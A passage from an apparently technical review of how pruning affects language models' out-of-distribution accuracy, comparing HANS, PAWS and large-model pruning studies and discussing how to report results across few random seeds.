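Differences in how the two studies count sparsity can't fully explain their conflicting results. Du and colleagues' 70% sparsity could be as much as 90% of the encoder weights, a level at which Liu and colleagues' subnetworks also do badly. But Du and colleagues' 20% is at most 26% of the encoder weights, well within the range where Liu and colleagues find improvements.

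Liu and colleagues' larger gains came from a debiasing loss. They first trained a simple linear classifier, the bias model, to predict the label from features of word overlap alone. During pruning, they multiplied its probabilities $p_b$ by the network's own probabilities $p_m$ and computed the loss on the result:

$$q = \operatorname{softmax}(\log p_m + \log p_b), \qquad L = -\log q_c$$

Here $c$ is the correct label. Suppose two pairs have full word overlap, but one is an entailment and the other is neutral. For both, the bias model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the network gives all three labels equal probability. The gradient pushes up the network's score for the correct label in proportion to $1 - q_c$, which is 0.2 for the entailment pair and 0.9 for the neutral pair. With the ordinary loss, it would be 0.67 for both. The debiasing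 loss therefore pushes the search only weakly to keep weights that just detect overlap, and much more strongly to keep weights that help with the exceptions.

This search uses no OOD examples, but it requires the researcher to know what the shortcut is. Liu and colleagues report exact results for two other models in their supplement. The subnetworks come from a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and the ± figures are standard deviations over four runs.

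| Network | RoBERTa-base: MNLI (%) | RoBERTa-base: HANS (%) | BERT-large: MNLI (%) | BERT-large: HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, ordinary loss | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 86.8 ± 0.1 | 69.4 ± 2.4 |
| Full, debiasing loss | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 76.2 ± 1.4 | 86.3 ± 0.2 | 76.3 ± 1.6 |
| 50% sparsity, debiasing loss | 85.4 ± 0.1 | 75.2 ± 0.6 | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 75.4 ± 0.6 |
| 70% sparsity, debiasing loss | 83.5 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 1.3 | 77.5 ± 6.1 | 60.2 ± 7.6 |
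| 70% sparsity, raised gradually from 50% | 84.4 ± 0.2 | 72.0 ± 1.2 | 84.8 ± 0.3 | 70.2 ± 2.2 |

At 50% sparsity, RoBERTa's subnetworks beat the ordinary full model by 6.8 points on HANS. But they don't beat the full model trained with the debiasing loss, and at 70% they are 4 to 8 points below it. The improvement therefore comes from the loss, and pruning reduces it. Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that subnetworks of a BERT-base model fine-tuned with the debiasing loss roughly matched that full model up to 70% sparsity but could not outperform it.

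Du and colleagues also found that changing the training objective recovers much of the lost accuracy. Their method identifies easy training examples by how their loss varies across sparsity levels. It then trains the pruned network to imitate the full model's predictions, after making those predictions less confident on the easy examples. At 40% sparsity, this raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the full model's 59.8%, without lowering MNLI accuracy. Unlike Liu and colleagues' bias model, the method doesn't need a description of the shortcut.

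Some of the benefit of the debiasing loss comes from the mask itself. Liu and colleagues took masks learned with this loss, reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them with the ordinary loss. These networks still did better than the ordinary full model on the OOD tests. Below 50% sparsity, masks learned on the pretrained BERT without training its weights also performed about as well as a fine-tuned full model.

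OOD results indirectly influenced the choice of checkpoint, which weakens the claim that these searches made no use of OOD data. At low sparsity, MNLI accuracy peaked early in the search, when accuracy on the OOD tests was still poor. Liu and colleagues explain in their supplement that they therefore considered only checkpoints from the last 30% of the search, and chose among those by ID accuracy. Nobody would have adopted that rule from ID results alone.

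To find the subnetworks with nearly 100% accuracy on HANS, Liu and colleagues had to include OOD examples in the search, so they added the 30,000 examples of the HANS training set to MNLI. The HANS training and test sets come from the same templates, so HANS is no longer out of distribution for this search. The result shows that a mask can turn a fine-tuned BERT into a network that handles those templates, but not that the mask could have been found without the HANS examples. The same approach narrowed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy on PAWS and FEVER but didn't close it.

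The two studies conflict much less than their summaries suggest, because Du and colleagues measured what ordinary pruning produces, while Liu and colleagues mostly asked which subnetworks exist. Pruning a model with an ordinary loss will probably lower its average accuracy on examples that break the shortcut. Liu and colleagues' small gains are an exception that longer training may explain.

### Removing heads without retraining

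Bhaskar and colleagues removed heads and left the remaining weights unchanged, so extra training can't affect their results. They also found that average OOD accuracy falls as sparsity rises. With three seeds at each sparsity level, HANS accuracy declined fairly smoothly, while MNLI accuracy fell slowly and varied little between seeds.

At 70% sparsity, nearly all of the 12 BERT subnetworks failed on almost every HANS subcase where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On the subcases where the shortcut works, they did slightly better than the full model. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would produce this pattern. Pruning the QQP model to 60% sparsity had a similar effect on PAWS.

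Ordinary test accuracy would have given some warning here. The subnetworks scored 74–76% on MNLI, against 83.3% for the full model, or 700 to 900 more errors on the development set. Bhaskar and colleagues call this accuracy respectable, but an engineer who wanted to preserve the full model's performance would probably reject these subnetworks. At 50% sparsity, MNLI accuracy is within about 3 points of the full model's, so the warning is much weaker.

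Retraining can remove most of the drop in ID accuracy that would warn of failure out of distribution. Du and colleagues' networks at 70% sparsity also almost always follow the shortcut on HANS, yet they lose only 2.4 points on MNLI. The surviving weights adapted to MNLI during fine-tuning, which restored accuracy on ordinary sentences but not on the rare ones. A small drop in ID accuracy is therefore less reassuring after retraining than in a frozen model.

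### The spread is zero at both ends

When a fixed model is pruned with different seeds, the spread from the pruning seed is zero at both extremes of sparsity. At 0%, every seed returns the original model, and at 100%, every seed returns the same empty network. In BERT, the spread is clearly above zero at 50% sparsity, so it must peak somewhere between the extremes. We can't tell from this alone where the peak is, or whether there is only one.

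This applies only when the full model stays fixed. If each run also uses a new fine-tuning seed, the spread is already large before pruning, as it was for McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT. The spread can also be above zero at full sparsity. An empty network gives every pair the same label, but that label could be "entailment" for one fine-tuned model and "neutral" for another. The first would then score 0% and the second 100% on the same non-entailment subcase.

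The average also limits the spread. Write each network's accuracy on a subcase as a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with mean $m$ across networks. Because $x^2 \le x$ for any such number, the mean of $x^2$ is at most $m$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2, \qquad \text{SD} \le \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

The standard deviation reaches this limit only if every network scores either 0% or 100%.

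| Mean accuracy | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible standard deviation (points) | 50 | 40 | 22 | 10 | 3 |

The limit shrinks to zero as the mean approaches zero, but slowly. With a mean of 1%, the standard deviation could still be 10 points if one network in a hundred got everything right and the others got everything wrong. Knowing the highest score $M$ gives a tighter limit, because then $x^2 \le Mx$ and

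$$\text{SD} \le \sqrt{m(M-m)}$$

If the mean is 1% and no network scores above 5%, the standard deviation is at most 2 points.

This explains the BERT results at 70% sparsity. Nearly all the subnetworks score close to zero on the non-entailment subcases, so the pruning seed no longer affects these scores much.

At 50% sparsity, the limit has little influence on the spread. RoBERTa's subnetworks had mean accuracies of 60% to 69% on four subcases, which would allow standard deviations of up to 46 to 49 points. The measured standard deviations were 8.9 to 12.2 points, or 19% to 26% of those limits. Each subnetwork had lost part of its ability on these subcases. If some had lost all of it and others none, the spread would have been close to the limit.

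Comparing the spread with its limit also helps interpret a smooth decline in the average. The average could fall smoothly because every run gets slightly worse at each sparsity level, or because runs collapse one after another at different levels. The spread would stay small in the first case and come close to the limit in the second. Bhaskar and colleagues' sparsity curve uses three seeds, too few to distinguish these patterns reliably.

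### GPT-2 shows the opposite trend

Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model to two sparsities, with 12 seeds at each. The full model did poorly on HANS even after ten passes through MNLI, and it scored above 30% on only one non-entailment subcase, clauses under "if". They therefore tested that subcase and two whose correct answer is "entailment", one with relative clauses and one with clauses under "since" ("Since the author slept, the actor ran" entails "The author slept").

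| Test | Full model (%) | 40% sparsity: mean ± std. dev. (%) | 60% sparsity: mean ± std. dev. (%) | Std. dev. as share of its limit, 40% → 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 82.0 | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 75.5 ± 0.8 | 1% → 2% |
| Clause under "if" (non-entailment) | 47.4 | 26.9 ± 5.8 | 33.9 ± 12.2 | 13% → 26% |
| Relative clause (entailment) | 100.0 | 98.1 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 9.8 | 8% → 28% |
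| Clause under "since" (entailment) | 88.8 | 92.0 ± 4.2 | 79.9 ± 11.7 | 15% → 29% |

On "if" clauses, the standard deviation of accuracy doubles between 40% and 60% sparsity. Twelve runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but if the accuracies follow a bell curve, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. At 60% sparsity, the subnetworks' accuracy ranges from 16.8% to 51.9%.

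The change in the average doesn't fully explain the wider spread. The last column divides each standard deviation by $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, the largest standard deviation possible when the mean accuracy is $m$. On relative clauses, nearly every subnetwork at 40% sparsity is close to 100%, so some of the increase in spread at higher sparsity comes from moving away from that ceiling. But on "if" clauses the largest possible standard deviation barely changes, from 44 to 47 points, while the actual spread doubles, so GPT-2's subnetworks do diverge more at 60% sparsity on this subcase.

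The average on "if" clauses also rises, from 26.9% to 33.9%, but accuracy on the other two subcases falls by 12 to 13 points. The sparser subnetworks therefore seem to be answering "entailment" less often rather than generalizing better.

Random guessing would have almost the same effect. Suppose moving to 60% sparsity replaces a share $g$ of answers with uniform guesses among the three MNLI labels. Guesses are right two thirds of the time on non-entailments and one third of the time on entailments. A 7-point rise on "if" clauses then requires a $g$ of about 0.18. The same value predicts 86.7% on relative clauses and 81.7% on clauses under "since", both within 2 points of the measured averages.

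This model predicts lower accuracy on MNLI than was observed (71% against 75.5%), so any guessing would have to be more common on the HANS sentences than on MNLI. Another possible explanation is that pruning exposes the "contradiction" shortcuts that Bhaskar and colleagues suspect in GPT-2. Both explanations involve a shift away from "entailment", and the averages can't distinguish between them. Neither implies that the sparser subnetworks understand "if" clauses better.

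Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on PAWS. Between 70% and 90% sparsity, some pruning methods raised the PAWS score while QQP performance fell sharply. Most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so a network that pruning has reduced to guessing can outscore a working one that relies on the shortcut. They advise accepting an OOD improvement only if ID performance has not dropped much. By that standard, GPT-2's rise on "if" clauses doesn't count as an improvement, because MNLI accuracy at 60% sparsity is 5 to 8 points below the full model's.

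The GPT-2 results also don't show at what sparsity the spread on the non-entailment subcases peaks, because it is still increasing at 60%, the highest sparsity tested. In BERT, this spread has mostly disappeared by 70%.

### Small spreads and failed searches

The spread at a given sparsity also depends on how well the search works. When Liu and colleagues pruned BERT-large directly to 70% sparsity, the standard deviation on HANS was 7.6 points, which they attribute in their supplement to searches that failed for some seeds. Raising the sparsity gradually from 50% to 70% reduced the standard deviation to 2.2 points and raised the average by 10 points. The failed searches would have been easy to notice from MNLI alone, where the standard deviation was 6.1 points under the direct method and 0.3 under the gradual one.

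In that example, the smaller spread came with better networks, but a small spread can also mean that every run failed. At 90% sparsity, Liu and colleagues' subnetworks of BERT-base scored 52.6 ± 0.9% on HANS, barely above the 50% that a network gets by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa's subnetworks at 50% sparsity scored 75.2 ± 0.6%. The standard deviations are nearly the same, but the RoBERTa runs consistently avoid the shortcut on many sentences where it fails, while the BERT runs may consistently follow it.

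## Whether the findings hold for large language models

The pruned networks in the HANS and PAWS experiments all have fewer than 400 million parameters. Engineers now prune models with 7 billion to 400 billion parameters, often without first fine-tuning them on a single task. Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution in extending their findings to models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The underspecification argument doesn't depend on model size. Pruning methods for large models also evaluate masks on a sample of ordinary text, which doesn't favour masks that preserve the model's behaviour on rare sentences.

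Large models learn from far more varied text than MNLI, so they may depend less on shortcuts such as word overlap. But more pretraining alone isn't enough, since RoBERTa's subnetworks still differed out of distribution.

Larger models also seem to tolerate pruning better. In *SliMOO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from two Llama-3.1 models. The 405-billion-parameter model kept 82% of its average score on two maths tests, and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 66%. The 8-billion-parameter model kept 73% after losing only an eighth of its layers.

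Finally, many pruning methods for large models leave much less to chance than a mask search with random noise at every training step.

### Where chance enters when there is no training

Wanda, which Sun and colleagues published in 2023, is a simple example of a one-shot method, which uses calibration data and no retraining:

1. Draw a calibration sample, typically 128 passages of web text, and run it through the model.
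2. For each input $j$ of a weight matrix, compute its overall size across all token positions $t$ in the sample: $a_j = \sqrt{\sum_t x_{tj}^2}$.
3. Score each weight by its own size times the size of its input: $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,a_j$.
4. In each row of the matrix, set the lowest-scoring half of the weights to zero (for 50% sparsity). Then go on to the next layer.

The only random step is the choice of passages. Suppose two weights in the same row are 0.020 and 0.030, and their inputs have sizes 3.2 and 2.0. The scores are 0.064 and 0.060, so the smaller weight ranks higher. If another sample gives sizes 3.1 and 2.1, the scores are 0.062 and 0.063, and the order flips. With 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, each input size comes from 262,144 positions, so two samples from the same source should usually agree closely, and only weights near the cutoff will switch between being kept and being pruned.

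These near-ties resemble the ones among BERT's heads, but their effect may be much smaller. The rough calculation used for BERT's heads allows a comparison. If $n$ borderline parts together contribute $T$ points of accuracy on some subcase, in equal shares, it gives a standard deviation across seeds of

$$\text{SD} = \frac{T}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

With $T = 40$, this gives 2.5 points for 64 heads and 0.0025 points for 64 million weights. Weights don't act independently, so the second figure is surely too low. Still, the calculation suggests that redrawing the calibration sample matters less when a method removes single weights than when it removes a few large parts. A wide spread is therefore more likely when a method removes whole layers, or the "experts" inside some large models.

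### The choice of calibration text

Changing the kind of text is a bigger intervention than redrawing the sample. Li and colleagues tested such a change on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. Their method first removes each layer on its own and records how far the model's predictions move on four kinds of text: general web text, commonsense questions, maths and code. Like Bhaskar and colleagues' search, it uses a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model, but it computes a separate score for each kind of text.

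An evolutionary search then starts from 128 masks. In each of 30 generations, it produces 64 new masks by swapping a removed layer for a kept one or by combining two earlier masks, then keeps the four with the best trade-offs.

The table gives the results of removing 20 layers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The other columns are average scores in percent.

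| Calibration text | Perplexity | Maths | Code | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Full model) | 5.73 | 52.5 | 58.3 | 72.3 |
| Even mix, 64K or 32K tokens of each kind | 9.89 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 66.9 |
| Even mix, 16K of each | 10.13 | 30.3 | 40.2 | 66.8 |
| Even mix, 8K of each | 10.39 | 29.0 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| Half web text | 9.81 | 29.3 | 34.4 | 65.5 |
| Half maths | 9.89 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 65.9 |
| Half code | 10.15 | 18.3 | 39.3 | 66.2 |
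| Half commonsense questions | 9.97 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 67.7 |

The last mask's perplexity is only 0.08 higher than the default mask's and its knowledge score is 0.8 points better, but it scores 14 points lower on both maths and code. Pruned models with similar scores on some ordinary tests can therefore differ widely on others, even at 70 billion parameters.

The mix that is half code raises the code score by 0.1 points but lowers the maths score by 16. A shortage of maths text can't explain this, because with the same total budget that mix contains about 44,000 tokens of maths, more than the 32,000 that were enough to find the default mask in an even mix. The search can evidently find other masks, and the balance of the sample affects which one it selects.

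The choice of text also affects other methods. When Li and colleagues used EvoPress, an earlier evolutionary search, to remove a third of the model's attention and feed-forward parts, the pruned model scored 10.3% on maths if the search used web text alone and 28.3% if it used the mixed sample.

Some of the difference between masks remains after retraining. With a quarter of the layers removed, the model pruned by EvoPress calibrated on web text scored 10.1 points lower on maths than the one pruned by Li and colleagues' method. Brief fine-tuning on about a quarter of a 939,000-example instruction dataset reduced the gap to 5.8 points.

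These results are only analogous to the HANS findings. Maths and code are different tasks from predicting web text, and a model can lose one ability without relying on a shortcut. The mixes also differ by design, whereas changing the calibration seed would draw new passages from the same mix.

### Searches that find the same layers

Li and colleagues also varied the search seed, and at 25% layer sparsity, three runs ended with the same mask. The search protects the first two and last two layers, which leaves about 10¹⁸ ways to choose which 20 of the other 76 to prune. Each run evaluates only about 2,000 masks, so this agreement isn't a coincidence.

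The masks in these runs were identical, so the pruned networks were too, and changing the search seed would not change the result on any test, including one where a shortcut fails. This is stronger evidence against extending the BERT findings to large language models than similar benchmark scores would be.

But the agreement applies to one configuration of the search. Raising the share of new masks made by combination from 0.3 to 0.5 gave the same mask, while lowering it to 0.1 gave a different one, which scored 33.2% in maths instead of 34.4%. Stopping after 20 generations gave 29.5%, and continuing to 40 gave 35.4%. Two engineers using slightly different settings could therefore get different networks, even though neither would see any variation when changing the seed.

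When the parts are smaller, the masks also no longer agree exactly. Li and colleagues ran five seeds with attention and feed-forward parts as separate units, removing a third of them. The standard deviations were 0.17 points on maths, 0.45 on code and 0.07 on knowledge. These are small, but so was the spread of RoBERTa's subnetworks on MNLI, so we can't infer from them whether the spread would be wide on tests that break shortcuts.

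Li and colleagues tested the reported masks on five benchmarks outside the search's four domains. On medical questions, for example, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 62.7% at 25% sparsity. These benchmarks are out of distribution for the search, but none was designed to make a particular shortcut fail. TruthfulQA comes closest, because its questions invite common misconceptions, and the score on it fell from 51.1% to 48.2%.

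*TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method, TALE, and also reports stable results. TALE tries removing each layer in turn, measures accuracy on validation examples from the target task, and permanently removes the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy falls too far. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and nine datasets, the standard deviations over five seeds were between 0.12 and 0.35 points.

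It is unclear what those seeds changed. The text calls them pruning seeds, but the table's caption attributes the variation to decoding and sampling. TALE's search has no random step once the validation set and the decoding are fixed. If the five runs all removed the same layers, we can learn little about pruning from the small spread. The pruning is also easy to reproduce, because the best models lost only about four layers on average and some lost just one.

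TALE removed the same layers with 500 and 1,000 validation examples in all six combinations of two models and three tasks. With the smallest validation set (100 or 200 examples), it removed different layers than with 500 in three of the six. For Llama 3.1 8B on easy science questions, the only change was from layer 22 to layer 21, but for Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, two of the five removed layers changed. A small sample can therefore affect which layers TALE removes, though Naim and colleagues don't report how much the alternative choices differ in accuracy.

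TALE also reports that removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on hard school maths problems from 39% to 59%. But when the prompt included eight worked examples, the full model scored 60.7%, and TALE found no layer worth removing. Removing the layer seems to have changed how the model handled a prompt without examples much more than how well it could do the maths. In other tests of large pruned models, a gap of 20 points could likewise come mostly from how the models handle the prompt.

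### Random removal of experts

Mixture-of-experts models show the widest spread. Each layer of these models has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which uses four of its 60 selectable experts in each layer, and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which uses six of 64.

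One baseline removes experts at random, with six seeds. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Experts removed | Qwen (%) | DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.5 ± 4.1 | 56.8 ± 11.6 |
| 50% | 53.5 ± 6.0 | 48.8 ± 8.2 |
| 75% | 41.7 ± 2.1 | 40.3 ± 2.5 |

Removing a quarter of Qwen's experts at random gave a score of 66.9% with seed 42 and 60.4% with the worst seed. Zeng and colleagues' method scored 66.2%. A researcher who ran only seed 42 would have concluded that random removal works better than choosing experts carefully.

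At least one other seed scored higher than seed 42. Scores with mean $m$, lowest value $L$ and highest value $M$ have a variance of at most $(M-m)(m-L)$, so the published mean, standard deviation and lowest score imply that at least one seed reached about 68%.

The spread between seeds varies with sparsity much as it does in small models. It is widest at 50% sparsity for Qwen and at 25%, the lowest sparsity tested, for DeepSeek. With 75% of the experts removed, the seeds differ much less and both models score close to chance. Chance is about 37.5% on average, because three of the six benchmarks offer two answers and three offer four.

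Random removal is a baseline, though, and nobody would choose it to prune a model for use. Networks pruned with different seeds are also not equally good on ordinary text. DeepSeek's perplexity ranged from 10.7 to 31.6 at 25% sparsity, so measuring it would have identified the bad networks. These networks are closer to the random selections in *When BERT Plays the Lottery* than to Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks.

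Zeng and colleagues tested their method and two others, each of which returns one mask for a given calibration sample. They did not redraw the sample, so it is unknown how much the masks would change with a different one.

### Variation that doesn't come from pruning

Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, measured the variation from sampling at inference. They ran an unpruned 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with the same weights to turn requests such as "turn off the kitchen light" into commands. In one test set, the model got 24.1% of the requests that needed several actions or devices right in some runs and wrong in others. A comparison of pruned models that samples answers would need repeated runs of each mask to separate this variation from differences between the masks.

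They also compared ten versions of the model, from unpruned to 90% of experts removed. Average accuracy on the same test set stayed nearly constant, but 14.1% of the results changed at least once. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of a pruning seed, because the versions differ in sparsity and each had its own round of fine-tuning.

The figures for three runs and ten versions aren't comparable either. If a model gets a request right 95% of the time, it has a 14% chance of giving both right and wrong answers over three independent runs and a 40% chance over ten.

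Zhang and colleagues' smart-home tests do score types of request separately. After a method called FLAP removed half of a 4-billion-parameter model, the model correctly withheld action on 99.9% of impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of possible ones, up from 7.7% before pruning. Scoring only the impossible requests would make this damage look like an improvement, as scoring only one half of HANS would.

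Fine-tuning seeds are another separate matter. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. They call it a large language model, but it has about 355 million parameters, and they did not prune it. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on QQP and 18.2 on RTE, a small entailment dataset, in its SuperGLUE version. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its formula gives a standard deviation.)

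The RTE figure probably reflects some runs failing to train. Mean accuracy was 69.6%. If two runs scored 50% and three scored 85%, the mean would be 71% and the standard deviation 17 points. Such failures are obvious from ordinary test accuracy, unlike the differences on HANS.

The same study's sounder example of similar accuracy with different predictions is QQP, where two runs gave different labels to about 4% of the question pairs despite almost equal accuracy. The study also uses MRPC as an example, reporting that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of examples. That figure must be wrong, because mean accuracy was 90.3%, which means an average pair of runs must both be right on at least 80.7%.

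### A direct test

The table compares what the five studies repeated and what they tested.

| Study | What changed between runs | Runs | Out-of-distribution tests | Subcases scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | search seed | 3 and 5 | five benchmarks outside the search's domains, on the reported masks only | no |
| Naim and colleagues | pruning or decoding (unclear) | 5 | none | no |
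| Zeng and colleagues | random choice of experts | 6 | new tasks, but none built to break a shortcut | no |
| Zhang and colleagues (smart homes) | sampled answers of an unpruned model | 3 | none | yes, by type of request |
| Zhou and colleagues (fine-tuning) | fine-tuning seed, no pruning | 5 | none | no |

None of these studies prunes a large model many times and scores every result on examples that break a shortcut. To adapt Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, researchers could take one open model with at least 7 billion parameters and draw 30 calibration samples from the same source. They would use each sample to prune the original model twice, once with Wanda and once with a method that removes whole layers. The simple calculation above predicts that scores will vary more when whole layers are removed, if different samples lead to different masks.

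Every pruned model would then answer ordinary questions and several types of shortcut-breaking questions, scored separately. Always taking the most probable answer would remove the variation from sampling. The questions should use new sentences, because HANS has been public since 2019 and large models may have seen it in training. The full model should answer most of the questions correctly both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise, a difference between masks could come from how the pruned models handle the prompt.

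Computing time isn't a serious obstacle. On Llama-3.1-70B, one of Li and colleagues' searches takes about 10.6 hours on two GPUs, so 30 would take about 640 GPU-hours, and Wanda needs no search.

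## How to report results from a few seeds

Pruning studies often run each method once or three times and compare the average results. When accuracy differs by 10 points or more between seeds, as it can on sentences where a shortcut fails, this can lead researchers to pick the wrong model, rank methods in the wrong order and miss much of the accuracy lost to pruning.

### Choosing a model by its ID accuracy

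A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers normally keep the one with the best ID accuracy. This choice helps out of distribution only if checkpoints with higher ID accuracy also do better on the harder test sets.

Zhou and colleagues checked this in the experiments they used to decompose the variance. Within each run, they computed the rank correlation between the checkpoints' accuracies on two test sets. The correlation was above 0.95 between the standard sets (SNLI and the two MNLI development sets) but low for most other pairs, especially those pairing a standard set with the stress tests for word overlap or numerical reasoning.

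They then selected checkpoints using much better data. For each harder test set, they chose the BERT-base checkpoint that did best on 80% of the examples and scored it on the other 20%. The table compares these scores with those from choosing the checkpoint on MNLI (mean ± standard deviation).

| Test set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI (%) | Checkpoint chosen on 80% of the same test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
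| HANS | 61.6 ± 1.6 | 64.3 ± 1.5 |
| Numerical stress test | 41.1 ± 3.5 | 48.2 ± 2.6 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 59.9 ± 0.9 | 66.0 ± 2.7 |
| Antonym stress test | 62.9 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.8 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 81.0 ± 0.5 |

Selecting checkpoints on MNLI missed some that were up to 7 points better. Better selection didn't consistently reduce the spread between seeds, which fell on the numerical test, tripled on the word-overlap test and hardly changed on HANS.

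This is also close to a best case for selection, because a random split of HANS puts sentences from the same template in both parts. It would be fairer to choose the model on some sentence patterns and report its accuracy on others.

### One run per method

Bhaskar and colleagues' 12 RoBERTa subnetworks, for example, averaged 62.2% on clauses under "if", with a standard deviation of 11.0 points, while the full model scored 83.1%.

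Suppose one pruning method is truly 5 points better than another on this subcase, and both have a standard deviation of 11 points. The difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of $11\sqrt{2} = 15.6$ points, so the worse method scores higher 37% of the time. Its mean is still higher 29% of the time with three runs of each, and 13% of the time with 12. Such a reversal happened to Zeng and colleagues, whose random baseline beat their method under seed 42.

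Another shortcut is to test the pruned model only on ordinary data and assume it keeps the full model's OOD accuracy. Here that would have overstated every subnetwork's OOD accuracy, by 3 to 38 points.

Testing one subnetwork doesn't settle the matter for the next one either. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for a thirteenth subnetwork is

$$62.2 \pm 2.20 \times 11.0 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 62 \pm 25$$

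or 37% to 87%. An engineer who prunes once and uses whatever comes out needs this interval. The interval for the average is much narrower, but it answers a question about the method.

### What three, five and twelve seeds can show

The usual 95% interval for an average over $n$ seeds is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds. The factor $t_{n-1}$ allows for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. It is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.20 for 12. The table applies this to the RoBERTa example, assuming a bell curve and a standard deviation of 11.

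| Seeds | 95% interval for the mean (points) | 95% interval for the standard deviation (points) | Difference between two methods detectable with 80% power (points) | Expected best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±27 | 6 to 69 | 34 | 71.5 |
| 5 | ±14 | 7 to 32 | 22 | 75.0 |
| 12 | ±7 | 8 to 19 | 13 | 80.1 |
| 30 | ±4 | 9 to 15 | 8 | 84.7 |

With three seeds, the interval for the mean runs from 35% to 90%, which includes both chance accuracy and the full model's accuracy.

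"80% power" means that a real difference of the stated size would come out as significant at the 5% level in 80% of experiments. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 11}{5}\right)^2 \approx 76$$

seeds for each method. At 90 minutes per search, that is 114 hours on one graphics card per method. It is affordable for a model as small as RoBERTa-base, but few studies run anywhere near that many seeds.

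The third column matters most for claims about the spread. Three runs constrain the spread so little that the upper limit, 69 points, is higher than the standard deviation of accuracy can be. If the true standard deviation is 11 points, three seeds give an estimate below 5.5 points in 22% of cases, so a small spread over three seeds is poor evidence that a method is stable.

The bell curve fits this example fairly well, because the lowest and highest of the 12 scores lie 1.5 and 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, about as expected for 12 draws from a bell curve. It fits other subcases badly, such as subject–object swaps, where McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT scored 19 ± 17%. Two standard deviations below that mean would be an impossible accuracy of −15%.

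A simpler interval runs from the lowest result to the highest and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With $n$ independent runs, it contains the median of all possible runs with probability $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^n$. That is 75% for three runs, 94% for five and 97% for six, so the interval needs at least six runs to serve as a 95% interval for the median.

### The best of twelve

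Reporting the best run inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. For 12 draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, or 80.1% here, close to the 79.8% that the best subnetwork scored. With 30 seeds, the expected maximum would be 84.7%, above the full model's 83.1%. A researcher could then report that pruning improves RoBERTa on "if" clauses, even though the average subnetwork scores 21 points below the full model.

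A best-of-12 score accurately describes how well one subnetwork classifies the test sentences. Someone could use the subnetwork that got 79.8%, but finding it took 12 searches and 1,000 labelled "if" clauses. Someone who selects on MNLI will probably get a score much closer to 62%.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, showed how much the choice of seed can change a score. They fine-tuned BERT-large hundreds of times per dataset, changing only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Their best run on the entailment dataset RTE scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model. On the paraphrase dataset MRPC, their best run beat the published score of RoBERTa, a stronger model. Some of the gain on RTE is probably luck on the validation set, which has only 277 examples, because they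 chose the best of 625 runs and evaluated each run up to 30 times.

Their remedy is to plot the expected best score against the number of runs. Given $N$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$, the expected best of $n$ random draws from them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

At $n = 1$ this is the plain average. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of runs, even if one team ran more.

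Comparing only the best and worst seeds also distorts significance tests. Dodge and colleagues did this with 25 seeds and reported a significant difference on every dataset. But with 25 groups of 25 runs and no real differences between groups, comparing the highest and lowest group averages typically gives $p \approx 0.008$. Their p-values for initial weights on MRPC ($p = 0.000002$) and RTE ($p = 0.0003$) are well below that, while those for data order on the same two datasets ($p = 0.008$ and $0.003$) are much closer to what the selection alone would produce.

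### Runs that fail

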